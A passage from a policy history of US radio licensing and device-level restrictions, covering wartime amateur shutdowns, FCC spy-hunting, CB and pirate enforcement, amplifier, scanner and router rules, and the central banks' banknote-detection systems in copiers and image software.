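The 1913 total of 1,496 stations includes ships and commercial stations. If amateurs had already received 1,185 licences by December 1912, only 311 would remain for all other stations and for amateurs who applied later, so the 1,185 may cover a longer period. Amateur radio then grew quickly. The bureau counted 6,089 licensed amateur transmitters in April 1917, and its chief inspector reported 14,179 in 1922, according to W2PA's *Broadcast Boundaries*, a history of the hobby.

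Some amateurs must have given up in 1912, and others carried on illegally. Nobody knows how many did either, because nobody had counted the stations beforehand. The examination does not seem to have been a great obstacle, since 90 percent of applicants at the Brooklyn Navy Yard in the first three weeks passed.

### Two wartime shutdowns

Every licence under the 1912 Act had to state that the president could close the station in time of war or public danger. President Wilson used this power on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War. The Navy then closed all licensed amateur transmitters and ordered amateurs to stop listening. Some people questioned whether the government had legal authority to ban receivers. A month before the Navy's order, the American Radio Relay League, an amateur organisation, had proposed that its members keep their receivers and listen for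 illegal transmissions.

The licensing records helped with recruitment as well as with the shutdown. When the Army and Navy suddenly needed radio operators, the Bureau of Navigation could use its lists to quickly contact nearly every available amateur in the country. Congress had introduced the licences to prevent interference, so this was a mild case of function creep. Amateurs could not transmit again until 1 October 1919, almost eleven months after the fighting stopped. By then all their licences had expired, so they had to apply for new ones.

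The FCC, which took over radio licensing in 1934, tightened the rules more gradually before the United States entered the Second World War. In June 1940 it banned amateurs from contacting foreign countries. It closed their stations when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, although some amateurs later operated radios for civil defence. Most Americans could still listen to whatever they liked, but citizens of enemy countries had to surrender their short-wave receivers. The FCC began letting amateurs back on the air in August 1945.

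### The Radio Intelligence Division

The FCC was poorly equipped to hunt spies when war broke out in Europe. None of its seven monitoring stations had a long-range direction finder, and one was on the grounds of a fort, where artillery practice disturbed the listeners. Roosevelt gave the FCC $1.6 million from an emergency fund in 1940 to build a better system, according to *The History of the Radio Intelligence Division* by George Sterling, who ran the division. About 80 percent of the division's men were current or former amateur radio operators.

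At its largest the division had 12 main monitoring stations, about 60 smaller ones and about 90 vehicles. Operators searched the usable wavelengths day and night for signals they did not recognise. They checked call signs and learned the "fist" of individual Morse operators, the rhythm with which each one tapped the key. If a signal remained unexplained, the main stations took bearings on it together. Sterling recalls in *The U.S. Hunt for Axis Agent Radios* that in an average month they took about 6,000 bearings and located more than 800 transmitters. Cars with concealed loop antennas then searched the neighbourhood. Inside a building, an investigator carried a meter he could hide in his palm, and its reading rose as he approached the right room.

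The division used this method to find a station in Washington. Early on 9 December 1941 an automatic receiver in one of its cars sounded an alarm at a strong signal, which monitors in Oregon also heard. When the station called again a few hours later, five other monitoring stations took bearings that crossed at Washington. Three cars then traced the signal to the German embassy. The antenna ran between two buildings, so investigators planned to climb into a manhole and cut the power to each building in turn. The State Department feared for American diplomats still in Germany, so the division set up two jammers instead of seizing the transmitter, and the station never called again.

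Sterling knew of only one other enemy station in US territory, and it turned out to be an FBI trap. A German-American told the FBI that the Nazis had recruited him, and the FBI built a station for him on Long Island and sent Hamburg false or harmless reports for more than a year. In June 1941 the FBI used leads from the messages to arrest 33 German agents.

A lack of spy transmitters could mean that the spies went undetected, and Sterling had an interest in praising his own division. But a captured German intelligence officer told American interrogators in 1945 that his service had never established a radio link from the United States. Sterling also reports that some Japanese agents asked to set up a transmitter, but their headquarters refused because the FCC would catch them. With radio closed to them, the agents whom the FBI found after 1941 had switched to other methods, such as secret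 ink.

Direction finders worked less well where the local police did not cooperate. The division's engineers helped Brazil arrest about 200 German agents in 1942 but failed in Argentina. Agents there would stop transmitting in the middle of a message and continue it from another transmitter several miles away, and Argentine officials gave little help.

The division also did routine work. In the year to June 1945, it found 46 unlicensed stations and investigated 1,445 complaints, according to the FCC report reprinted alongside the Radio News article. Budget cuts reduced the staff from 468 to 328 that year.

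### Reports of illegal signals on the West Coast

In 1942 the Army forced about 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, to leave the West Coast. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who ordered the removal, justified it partly by citing hundreds of reports that people on shore were signalling to enemy ships by light and radio. Attorney General Francis Biddle asked the FCC about these claims in February 1944, after the War Department published DeWitt's account.

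The FCC (1944) replied in April. In hundreds of cases between December 1941 and July 1942, its monitors had identified a suspicious signal simply by listening to it, and every one was legitimate. Another 760 reports required a search by vehicles with direction finders:

| What the searchers found | Reports |
|---|---|
| No radio signal at all | 641 |
| US and foreign commercial stations | 65 |
| US Army stations | 21 |
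| Local police stations | 12 |
| Japanese stations in Japanese territory | 10 |
| US Navy stations | 8 |
| Home phonographs that played records through a nearby radio | 3 |
| Unlawful transmitters | 0 |

The printers in section one's hypothetical city stopped 99 real forgeries while making thousands of mistakes. On the West Coast, by contrast, every report was a false positive. Many came from the Army and the Navy, which were sometimes reporting their own transmitters.

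The letter also contradicted DeWitt's claim that suspicious signals had almost stopped after the removal. West Coast reports continued, rising and falling with those in the rest of the country. In January 1942 DeWitt had worried that searchers might not be able to narrow a transmitter's location to less than a city block. The FCC replied that its staff already had equipment that could find the exact room. It had also kept DeWitt's headquarters continuously informed.

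This evidence did not help the people in the camps. Later in 1944 the Supreme Court considered the case of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave his home in California. Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote telling the Court that the department disputed DeWitt's account of the signalling, but senior officials weakened it. The Court upheld Korematsu's conviction six to three. A federal judge set the conviction aside in 1984, after researchers found documents showing that the government had withheld evidence.

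### The scarcity argument

Licensing amateurs mostly meant deciding who could use which wavelength, but broadcasting raised the harder question of whether a government could choose who would speak to the public. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the Secretary of Commerce could not hold a broadcaster to an assigned wavelength. Within eight months, almost 200 new stations went on the air, existing ones changed wavelength or raised their power, and listeners in many places could hear nothing clearly. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission that could refuse licences and had to serve the public interest.

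The FCC inherited this power and in 1941 used it against the national networks. Its new rules denied licences to stations whose contracts gave a network too much control over their programmes. The rules also led NBC to sell one of its two networks, which became ABC. NBC and CBS sued, arguing among other things that the rules violated their freedom of speech.

In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to two that refusing a radio licence on public-interest grounds does not deny free speech. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that some applicants must be turned away because more people want to broadcast than the available wavelengths can accommodate, and nobody could be heard if they all transmitted. He held that the FCC could consider which applicants would serve the public better, as well as preventing interference. But he said the case would have been quite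 different if the FCC had chosen among applicants according to their political, economic or social views.

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase disputed the argument that scarce frequencies justify government control over who may broadcast. He pointed out that land, labour and newsprint are scarce too, yet nobody concludes that the government should decide who may publish a newspaper. Coase thought that interference arose because nobody had a clear right to a wavelength, and that the government could define such rights and sell them. The FCC has auctioned many licences since 1994, but an authority must still define the rights and act against those who violate them.

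American courts have mostly confined the scarcity argument to broadcasting. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked, although it had upheld a comparable rule for radio five years earlier. In 1997 it held that the internet was not scarce in the way broadcast wavelengths were. The English Crown could not have used the argument to justify controlling printing presses either, because presses did not interfere with one another as radio stations can.

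### The amateur bargain today

Amateurs now have far more freedom than the 1912 Act allowed. They can use many bands, transmit with up to 1,500 watts and build or modify their own equipment, while most other radio users must buy sets with limits built in. In exchange they accept several conditions, including passing a written examination run by volunteers. The basic test has 35 questions on the rules, radio theory and safety, and candidates need 26 correct answers.

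The FCC assigns each licensed amateur operator a call sign, which the operator must transmit at least every ten minutes and at the end of each contact. Anyone can look up the call sign in a public database and find the holder's name and mailing address. Amateurs may not transmit for pay or broadcast to the general public.

Amateur radio operators may not encode a message to hide its meaning, apart from a few exceptions such as commands to a satellite. Digital formats are lawful if the encoding method is public. The ban lets any listener check whether someone is using amateur frequencies for business or crime, but it also prevents amateurs from having private conversations by radio. This can be awkward when volunteers handle medical information after a disaster. In 2013 the FCC rejected a petition to allow encryption in emergencies.

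Amateurs do much of the policing themselves. Under an agreement with the FCC, the American Radio Relay League trains volunteers who listen for violations, send friendly notices to the operators and pass serious cases to the government. Unlike the Stationers' Company, the volunteers can only listen and report, and they have no competitors to shut down. They benefit from clear wavelengths, and most amateurs worked for their licences and would not like to lose them. KB6NU put the number of licensed American amateurs at close to 707,000 in 2012.

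### Citizens Band

The FCC created Citizens Band (CB) in the 1940s for people who wanted short-range radio without having to learn how it worked. Users needed a licence and a call sign but took no examination. They filled in a form, paid a fee and promised to follow the rules.

Licensing of citizens band (CB) radio broke down in the 1970s. After the 1973 oil crisis, Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and truck drivers used CB to find fuel and warn each other about police. Millions of other drivers then bought sets. Many never applied for a licence and used nicknames, or "handles", instead of call signs. Some added illegal amplifiers. The FCC cut the licence fee from $20 to $4 in 1975, let buyers start transmitting on a temporary permit in 1976, and dropped the fee and added 17 channels in 1977. Its staff still could not keep up with the applications.

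In 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to stop licensing individual users of citizens band (CB) radio, and the FCC did so the following year. It kept its limits on power and conversation length, and users still had to use a type of radio it had approved.

Investigators could locate a CB transmitter with the methods that had found the German embassy's, but they could not do this for millions of users, many of whom were in moving vehicles and transmitted for only a minute at a time. Even the wartime division had only about 90 cars. Each user also did little harm, because the signals usually travelled only a few miles. The threat of losing a licence was weaker for CB users than for amateurs, because a CB licence added little to what people could already do with a radio bought in a shop, while amateurs had to study for theirs.

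### Fines for pirate broadcasters

A pirate broadcaster runs a radio station for the public without a licence, often on an FM frequency that seems unused. These stations are much easier to police than CB users, because they stay in one place and transmit for hours. They can also drown out a licensed station, including its emergency warnings. Most operate in a few large cities, such as New York, Boston and Miami.

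The PIRATE Act of 2020 raised the maximum fines for pirate broadcasting to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total. The FCC adjusts these limits for inflation, and by 2025 they were about $122,700 and $2.45 million. The law also requires yearly sweeps of the five cities with the most pirate stations. Landlords who knowingly let a pirate broadcast from their buildings can face the same fines, which makes them gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense. In 2023 the FCC fined two brothers about $2.3 million for running a station in Queens, New York.

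Fines are easier to impose than to collect. The Justice Department has to sue an operator who does not pay, and many operators have little money. A transmitter is cheap to replace, and a station that closes can reopen from another roof.

Some pirate stations serve immigrants in languages that commercial stations do not use, and their operators argue that they cannot afford a licensed station. The FCC partly accepted this argument in 2000, when it created licences for non-commercial FM stations of up to 100 watts. Established broadcasters objected that the new stations would cause interference. Congress then restricted where the new stations could operate and barred anyone who had broadcast illegally from getting one of the licences.

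## Restrictions built into radio equipment

The FCC could not license or catch millions of Citizens Band radio users, so it also regulated the equipment they bought. In the 1970s it tried to keep illegal amplifiers off the market. Congress and the FCC later restricted scanners that could pick up phone calls, and the FCC restricted the software in Wi-Fi routers. All three restrictions also limited people who had done nothing wrong.

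### How equipment approval works

Before a company can sell most radio transmitters in the United States, an accredited laboratory has to test a sample, measuring its power, frequencies and any stray signals. A private certification body that the FCC recognises then reviews the results and issues a certificate, and the company puts an identification number on every unit. Devices less likely to cause interference, such as computer monitors, need only the supplier's declaration that they comply, backed by tests.

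The certificate covers the design, so one set of tests can cover a million radios. Any change that affects the radio may need new approval.

Policing owners was much harder. In 1975 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the FCC's travelling enforcement teams had not significantly deterred CB violators. Violators seldom identified themselves, so tracing them was slow. Manufacturers are easier to reach, for the reasons Cheng gives. But approval applies when a product goes on the market, so it does little about equipment that people already own or modify at home.

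### Amplifiers for Citizens Band

CB sets could legally transmit at up to 4 watts. Some users boosted their signal with a separate amplifier, although the FCC had banned this, and the stronger signals often spoiled television reception nearby. The FCC's field offices received 80,816 interference complaints in the 1976 fiscal year, and 83 percent involved CB. The FCC investigated 72 randomly chosen cases of CB interference with television and blamed illegal amplifiers for at least 46 percent (Federal Register, 1978). Even a fully effective ban on amplifiers might therefore have left about half of these cases unsolved.

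CB operates at about 27 megahertz (MHz), or 27 million waves per second. The nearest amateur band, the 10-metre band, runs from 28 to 29.7 MHz. Because the two are so close, a rule against CB amplifiers could easily catch amateur ones too. The FCC drew the line in three different places:

| Year | What companies could not sell | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Amplifiers that worked between 24 and 35 MHz, unless they also covered four amateur bands | Companies sold CB users amplifiers that covered all four bands |
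| 1978 | Any amplifier that worked between 24 and 35 MHz | Amateurs could no longer buy new commercial amplifiers for the 10-metre band |
| 2006 | Amplifiers that worked between 26 and 28 MHz | Companies could again sell amplifiers for the 10-metre band |

The 1975 rule failed almost immediately. Manufacturers designed "broad-band linears" that met the exemption for amateur equipment but were meant for CB. These amplifiers also produced more stray signals than the ones they replaced, so the rule made interference worse in some cases.

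In 1978 the FCC removed the exemption and required approval for all amateur amplifiers that worked below 144 MHz. It also told its laboratory to look for features that made an amplifier suitable for citizens band (CB) radio. An amateur transmitter usually supplied about 100 watts and had a contact that switched the amplifier on. A CB set supplied 4 watts and could not legally have such a contact. The laboratory would therefore normally reject an amplifier that switched itself on when it detected a signal, or that boosted weak signals more than an amateur needed.

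Licensed amateurs objected that the rules penalised them for other people's offences. They could still build one amplifier of a given model each year, though not from a kit, or modify a commercial one. They could also keep amplifiers they bought before the rules took effect. But an amateur who lacked the skill or time to build an amplifier for the 10-metre band had to find a used one. Many commenters suggested that shops instead ask buyers for an amateur licence. The FCC left that idea to a separate proceeding.

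Commissioner White partly dissented, arguing that requiring approval for amplifiers was enough because using one with a CB set was already illegal. The American Radio Relay League sued, and in 1980 a federal appeals court upheld the rules. The court added that it might have been more reluctant to restrict "innocent amateur radio operators" if it had been writing the rules itself.

The FCC repealed much of the ban 28 years after adopting it. The FCC explained in *Amendment of Part 97 of the Commission's Rules* (2006) that manufacturers had found ways to block particular frequencies, so it could let them sell amplifiers for the 10-metre band and the newer 12-metre band. It kept the block on 26 to 28 MHz because it was still receiving complaints about overpowered CB. It also dropped its definition of an amplifier kit, which could have covered almost any collection of electronic parts.

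CB interference with television had fallen sharply by then, but there is little evidence that the amplifier rules were responsible. In its filed comments, the league (ARRL, 2016) attributed the fall to people switching from CB to mobile phones and other radio services, and from broadcast television to cable and satellite. The league was arguing for looser rules, so it had reason to play down their effect, but those changes would have reduced complaints under any rule.

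Illegal amplifiers also stayed on sale. ARRL's *FCC Targets Online Retailer in Citation* describes a 2013 case in which a website offered 50 models with outputs of 120 to 8,200 watts. None appeared to have FCC approval. The most powerful had about 2,000 times the output of a legal CB set and more than five times the amateur limit.

One 1978 restriction, which barred amateur amplifiers from boosting a signal by more than 15 decibels (about 32 times), outlasted the repeal. Some newer amateur radios produce about 5 watts, so a single amplifier could raise their output to only about 160 watts, although amateurs may use 1,500. In 2016, the manufacturer Expert Linears asked the FCC to remove the limit. The FCC refused to exempt the company while considering the request, according to ARRL's *FCC Denies Expert Linears Request for Waiver of 15 dB Rule*.

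The latest change was small. In October 2025 the FCC voted to delete almost 400 wireless rules that it considered obsolete, as ARRL's *Obsolete Part 97 Rules to be Deleted February 10, 2026* (2025) reports. One was the clause that protected amplifiers bought before 28 April 1978, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *Obsolete Part 97 Rules Deleted Today* (2026). The block on CB frequencies was still in place in June 2026, when the eCFR's *External radio frequency power amplifiers*, the government's online text of the rule, barred amplification between 26 and 28 MHz and designs that owners could easily modify to provide it.

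### Scanners and cellular calls

A scanner is a receiver that steps quickly through many frequencies and stops when it finds a signal. People use scanners to follow police, fire and aircraft radio. Early American mobile phones sent calls as ordinary analogue radio signals, so a scanner that covered the right frequencies could pick them up. In 1986 Congress made it illegal to listen to these calls, but eavesdroppers were almost impossible to catch because a receiver, unlike a transmitter, isn't designed to send out a signal.

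Some scanner manufacturers voluntarily blocked the cellular frequencies, but owners of several Radio Shack models could remove the block by cutting one small component. Before Congress acted, more than 22 brands of scanner could receive cellular calls, according to a 1999 report by the U.S. House of Representatives.

Congress restricted radio scanners in October 1992, in a law that was mostly about premium-rate telephone numbers. The RadioReference Wiki's *Cell blocked* traces the scanner clause to an amendment by Senator Larry Pressler three weeks before the law took effect. According to the text on govinfo, the government's publications site, the clause gave the FCC 180 days to stop approving scanners that could receive cellular frequencies, that users could readily alter to do so, or that could be equipped with decoders for digital cellular calls. The FCC also banned the manufacture and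 import of such scanners, and of converter kits that would let an ordinary scanner receive cellular calls.

The law did not apply to scanners that people already owned. In December 1996 a Florida couple used a scanner to record a conference call between House Speaker Newt Gingrich and other Republican leaders, one of whom was on a mobile phone. The recording reached the newspapers. The couple pleaded guilty to violating the 1986 law against listening in, and each paid a $500 fine.

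The FCC responded to continued tampering with stricter design rules. *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999) required each scanner to carry a label warning that modifying it to receive cellular calls was illegal. Manufacturers also had to make the tuning circuits inaccessible, so that trying to alter them would probably ruin the scanner. This was an early anti-circumvention rule for a consumer device, and legislators have since proposed similar bans on circumventing gun-blocking software in 3D printers.

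ARRL's *FCC Issues Strengthened Scanner Receiver Rules* (1999) warned that a broader definition of "scanning receiver" would extend the rules to new amateur radios that scanned outside the amateur bands, despite some exemptions for amateurs. In 1998, the U.S. House had considered a bill to block the frequencies of a newer mobile service, but Congress did not enact it.

Ordinary listeners lost little from the block itself, because they had no right to hear the calls and could still buy scanners for police and fire channels. The restrictions mainly burdened manufacturers, who had to redesign products, and hobbyists who wanted to repair or adapt their own receivers.

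Encryption would have protected the calls without restricting anyone's equipment. An encrypted phone scrambles each call with a key that only the phone and the network hold, so a listener hears noise even with an old, foreign or home-made scanner. But encryption would have been expensive in 1992, when about 11 million Americans had cellular phones, because the networks would have had to replace most of the phones and many of the base stations.

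Phone companies gradually switched to digital systems anyway, and ordinary scanners could not turn digital signals into speech. Digital calls were not perfectly private, since cryptographers in 1997 broke a cipher that protected the numbers callers dialled on some American phones, but eavesdropping now took expertise rather than a shop-bought scanner. The FCC let companies close their analogue networks in 2008. The scanner ban remained in the statute, although the analogue calls it was written to protect had largely disappeared.

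### The software in Wi-Fi routers

In the 2010s manufacturers increasingly used software to set a radio's power and frequency. Owners can often replace the firmware of a Wi-Fi router, the built-in software that controls it. Volunteers write alternatives, such as OpenWrt and DD-WRT, that add features or fix security holes after the manufacturer stops providing updates. Amateur radio operators also use such firmware to turn cheap routers into emergency networks on frequencies their licences cover.

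Routers share parts of the 5 GHz band with weather radar that warns airports of dangerous winds. They may use those channels only if they check for radar and switch channels when they detect it. The FCC had traced interference at some airports to wireless equipment that operators had modified or set up wrongly, so in 2014 it required manufacturers to prevent users from changing 5 GHz devices in ways that would break the radio limits.

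The rule covered radio settings, but in its March 2015 guidance the FCC also asked manufacturers how they prevented the installation of third-party firmware, naming DD-WRT as an example. In many routers the same firmware controlled the radio and everything else, so the cheapest way to satisfy the FCC was to accept only the manufacturer's own software. Manufacturers could have locked the radio settings separately and left the rest open, but that meant extra engineering for a product with thin profits. Chipmakers would face a similar choice under proposals to build control functions into AI chips.

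In October 2015, about 260 engineers and researchers, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, proposed instead that manufacturers publish their router code and supply regular security updates. The FCC revised its guidance the next month and said it did not intend to ban open-source firmware, but manufacturers still had to choose how to comply.

The rules did not force manufacturers to lock out third-party firmware completely. TP-Link, a large Chinese manufacturer, did shut it out, but Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) reports that Asus told customers it would keep supporting people who modified its routers.

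In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 for breaking a different rule. Countries allow different power levels for Wi-Fi, so manufacturers often sell one model worldwide and set it up for each country with a code. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) explains that TP-Link had let American users change the code, which could raise their routers' power above the legal limit. The violation involved the 2.4 GHz band, while the firmware dispute was about 5 GHz. TP-Link supplied the unlawful setting itself, so users didn't need third-party firmware to use it.

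The FCC nevertheless used the settlement to address the lockout. TP-Link promised to work with open-source developers and chip manufacturers so that customers could install other firmware, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. The company also had to look for ways to allow this on 5 GHz routers while protecting the radio settings. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed the deal as a win for open source and described the lockout as an unintended consequence of the FCC's policy. But the settlement left other manufacturers free to lock their routers.

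### Approval as a national-security tool

The FCC now also uses equipment approval to keep out products because they are made abroad. Communications equipment on its Covered List, which national-security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, cannot get approval. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that the list used to name particular companies but now includes whole categories of foreign-made products. By September 2026 these included drones, consumer routers and robot vacuum cleaners. The stated reasons are cybersecurity and dependence on foreign suppliers. The ban applies to every foreign country, though lawyers widely understand China to be the target.

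A system designed to prevent radio interference now decides which countries' products Americans can buy, which is function creep. The ban on routers is also very broad. Hively (2026) reported in July that no consumer Wi-Fi router is entirely American-made.

In practice, sales of new models depend on exemptions. Asus has one until 6 March 2028, while TP-Link was still waiting in September, according to TechSpot's *Asus routers escape US router ban, but TP-Link is still waiting* (2026). Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers* reports that the FCC also had to grant internet providers a one-year waiver so they could modify foreign-made routers it had already exempted.

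Models that the FCC approved before adding their category to the list can stay on sale, but any new version needs new approval. A company without an exemption can therefore keep selling an old router but not an improved one, even if the improved one is more secure.

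## Copiers and image software that refuse to reproduce banknotes

Central banks asked the makers of copiers, scanners and image-editing programs to build in technology that blocks the reproduction of banknotes. Compliance was voluntary, because central banks could not keep a product off the market until it met their rules, as the FCC could with radios. They paid for the technology, gave it away and kept most of the details secret.

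### The central banks' study group

Banknote designers first relied on fine lines that turned into visible ripples when a low-resolution machine copied them. Better copiers reproduced the lines cleanly (Murdoch 2006, *Software detection of banknote images*). In January 1993 the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, formed Special Study Group 2 with European banknote printers and Australia to find ways to reduce counterfeiting with colour copiers and with scanners connected to personal computers.

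The group's chairman, A. Armand, described its first two and a half years in a 1995 letter to Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, which EFF has published. The Bank of Japan had suggested working with Japanese copier manufacturers. Members of their trade association, the JBMA, made all the world's colour copiers, so the central banks had to persuade only one association.

Armand reported on three technologies. The first was a common mark that central banks would print on their notes and copiers would recognise. The Japanese company Omron had developed it for the JBMA, and the group expected manufacturers to be able to install the technology in new copiers from August 1996. But central banks would have to redesign their notes, and forgers might get around the mark if the public learned what it was for.

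The second technology used special fibres in the paper, which a copier would detect with microwaves. It needed no redesign and seemed harder to defeat. The central banks wanted copiers to have both detectors, because a forger working by trial and error would struggle to beat two unrelated ones. But the JBMA had no experience with microwaves in copiers and worried that the parts would not work together. By 1998 the developers had switched to radio waves but still had not convinced the JBMA.

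The third technology, already in use, let police trace a copy to a particular machine, as the hidden marks on colour laser printouts do.

The group also expected that governments might one day have to ban imports of copiers and scanners that lacked the protection, and it asked experts to study the legal problems. It later became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which had 27 members in early 2004 and now has 36, according to its *About CBCDG*.

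### Small circles for copiers

Many banknotes carry a pattern of small circles that colour copiers detect. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed the pattern in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation, after the euro and the constellation Orion. Designers work the circles into the background. On the US $20 note introduced in 2003, they are the zeros in the small yellow 20s.

A copier scans the page, searches the image for circles in a particular arrangement and stops if it finds them. This pattern was both necessary and sufficient to stop the copier tested in Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* (2004).

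Central banks have an advantage because they design the banknotes that copiers and image software must recognise, so they can add a mark to them. A 3D printer that has to refuse gun parts has no such mark to detect, because the people who design the parts do not add one.

### A watermark for computers

The central banks thought scanners and personal computers were a greater threat than copiers. By 1998 they were paying the American company Digimarc to develop a digital watermark, which is information hidden in an image through changes too small for people to notice. A Digimarc patent, Rhoads's *Methods for identifying equipment used in counterfeiting* (2004), describes the general method, which slightly alters a banknote's fine lines so that they encode data. When somebody scans the note, software reads the data and recognises the image as money. The central banks' version is secret and may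 work differently.

Minutes of a June 1998 meeting, also published by EFF, show that Digimarc offered to block copying when a user scans the note, opens the image file or prints it. The company thought false positives were very unlikely because the mark contained digital information. Delegates worried about hackers, how quickly the software would spread and open-ended royalties.

The delegates also worried about depending on one supplier. The central banks owned the common marks for copiers, so any company could build its own detector. Digimarc, however, had adapted a system it already owned, which made it harder to say what belonged to the central banks. The delegates still provisionally planned to pay Digimarc $1.5 million for 1999.

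The G10 governors authorised a system to deter counterfeiting with personal computers in May 2000 and urged the industry to support it, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000). In March 2004 the central banks announced the finished product, the Counterfeit Deterrence System. If a user tries to process a protected note, a program that uses the system stops, displays a message and refers the user to a website about the rules for reproducing money. Digimarc's contract for the system now runs to the end of 2029, according to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*.

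### Murdoch's tests

People first assumed the software looked for the same circles as the copiers. In 2004 Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, tested this by automatically generating images and checking whether Adobe's Photoshop CS and Jasc's Paint Shop Pro treated them as banknotes.

The software did not detect one image from a £10 note, even though the image contained all the note's known circle patterns. When Murdoch added a single column of pixels at the edge, the software detected it, and continued to do so after he blanked out the circles. Both programs also rejected part of a $20 note that contained no circles. The circles were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for detection, and Murdoch concluded that the software probably did not use them.

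He also ruled out the simpler explanation that the programs measured the mix of colours, because an image with exactly the same colours in a different arrangement opened normally.

Both programs gave the same unusual results on borderline images, which suggested that they contained the same code. Murdoch examined the code and found the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock symbol. News reports later confirmed that Digimarc had written it.

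The software could recognise a banknote from a small part of it. Murdoch cut squares from a scan of a £20 note to find the smallest ones the software would still recognise. The three smallest he published were between 319 and 362 pixels wide. A 319-pixel square covers about 1.5 percent of the scan, so whatever the software detects must appear in many parts of the note. This makes the system harder to defeat by cropping than one that relied on a few printed circles.

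The programs were quick to reject unaltered banknotes and open ordinary pictures, but they took a few extra seconds over borderline images. Based on these response times, Murdoch suggested that the detector runs a series of tests and adds up a score. The program refuses the image if the score rises above an upper limit and opens it if the score falls below a lower one. It runs another, slower test only if the score is between the two. This design would spare most users any noticeable delay.

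Murdoch could not produce any false positives, although false negatives were reportedly easy to produce. He thought the designers had chosen to miss some banknotes to avoid blocking ordinary pictures. Adobe explained that it had rejected earlier versions because they blocked too many lawful images, so Digimarc's confidence in 1998 was evidently premature.

Adobe's choice makes sense because almost every job is lawful, as in section one's hypothetical city. Photographers and designers would blame Adobe for each picture it wrongly blocked, but the company would lose nothing by missing a forgery.

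### Ways around the refusal

Murdoch also measured how much he could distort part of a banknote, for example by compressing or rotating it, before the software stopped recognising it. Enough distortion always prevented recognition, though it could also spoil the picture for a forger. Since the detector runs on the user's own computer, a skilled programmer may be able to bypass it. Many people also own older machines and programs that never had a detector.

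Free software is a particular problem because anyone may change its code. When newspapers reported European plans for a compulsory system, the journalist Declan McCullagh doubted that the developers of GIMP, a free image editor, would care what a distant government demanded. His comment accompanies a copy of Thompson's *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers* (2004).

Forgers can also use methods the software does not affect. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) reports that most of the $68 million in fake dollars recovered abroad in fiscal year 2013 came from commercial printing presses. In the United States, one woman made up to $20,000 over two years by removing the ink from genuine $5 notes and reprinting them as $50 and $100 notes on a Hewlett-Packard printer.

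### Secret agreements with manufacturers

The banknote detection system reached the public before the central banks announced it. Photoshop CS went on sale in October 2003, and a customer complained in an online forum that the program behaved strangely when opening a picture of a $20 note. In January 2004 Adobe admitted that it had added the detector at the request of governments and central banks.

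According to GCN, the Federal Reserve gave manufacturers the code for free but would not say how many used it, because it had signed confidentiality agreements. The central banks had also asked Adobe not to publicise the feature. Adobe said it was not the first company to install the system.

Officials had prepared answers for the press in *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS* (2008), a confidential draft that probably dates from 2003, since it refers to the end of that year as still to come. According to the draft, all major inkjet manufacturers were cooperating, and millions of devices already had the system. Staff were to keep to the agreed wording and not name any company. If asked what stopped colour copiers from copying American notes, they were to say that the government did not discuss confidential features.

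Secrecy made some sense, because the central banks had known since 1995 that publicity could help forgers defeat the copier mark. But companies were also installing code they could not fully inspect. Adobe and Jasc told Murdoch that they had no access to the source code or the details of the algorithm.

Security experts disagreed about the arrangement. Bruce Schneier praised the technology, but Gene Spafford of Purdue University thought Adobe should have told customers about it prominently, and asked how closely the company had been able to check that the code was stable and did only what its suppliers promised. Their views appear in a news story that officials circulated by email, Cameron and Littman's *Adobe & the BEP* (2004).

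Unlike many of Kraakman's gatekeepers, the copier and software companies cooperated without the threat of liability. The system cost them little because the central banks had paid to develop it, and no manufacturer wanted a reputation for helping forgers. The companies also knew that governments might legislate if they refused.

### The European plan for a compulsory system

The European Central Bank (ECB) wanted a law that would force companies to include anti-counterfeiting technology, and at its request OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, considered one. According to the ECB, the law would cover equipment and software that could capture, transfer, edit or produce digital images for counterfeiting. Read broadly, that could have included cameras as well as scanners and printers.

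In May 2004 a European Commission spokeswoman told European Voice (2004) that the law was "on ice". OLAF thought it was further away than a year earlier, because talks with the industry were going well and voluntary agreements might be enough. An ECB expert said the bank and the Commission could still seek legislation if the talks failed.

The ECB continued to seek a law for a time. Ten days after the spokeswoman's remarks appeared, *The Observer* reported that the EU would draft the law by the end of the year. In August the ECB's *Euro banknotes* (2004) repeated the bank's wish for a law binding manufacturers and importers across the EU and mentioned a public consultation.

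The proposal then seems to have faded away. A year later, the ECB's *The euro banknotes* (2005) named three main defences against counterfeiting: features on the notes, public education and police work. Its discussion of counterfeiting did not mention compulsory software. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* still describes manufacturers' participation as voluntary, but adds that some countries are considering legislation or import restrictions.

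### Digital counterfeiting kept growing

The share of American counterfeits that forgers made with computers, printers and copiers rose both before and after the system appeared:

| Year | Digital share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Less than 1% | Counterfeit notes detected in the US |
| 2002 | Nearly 40% | Counterfeit notes detected in the US |
| 2005 | 54% | Value of counterfeits passed or seized in the US |
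| 2013 | Nearly 60% | Value of counterfeits recovered in the US |

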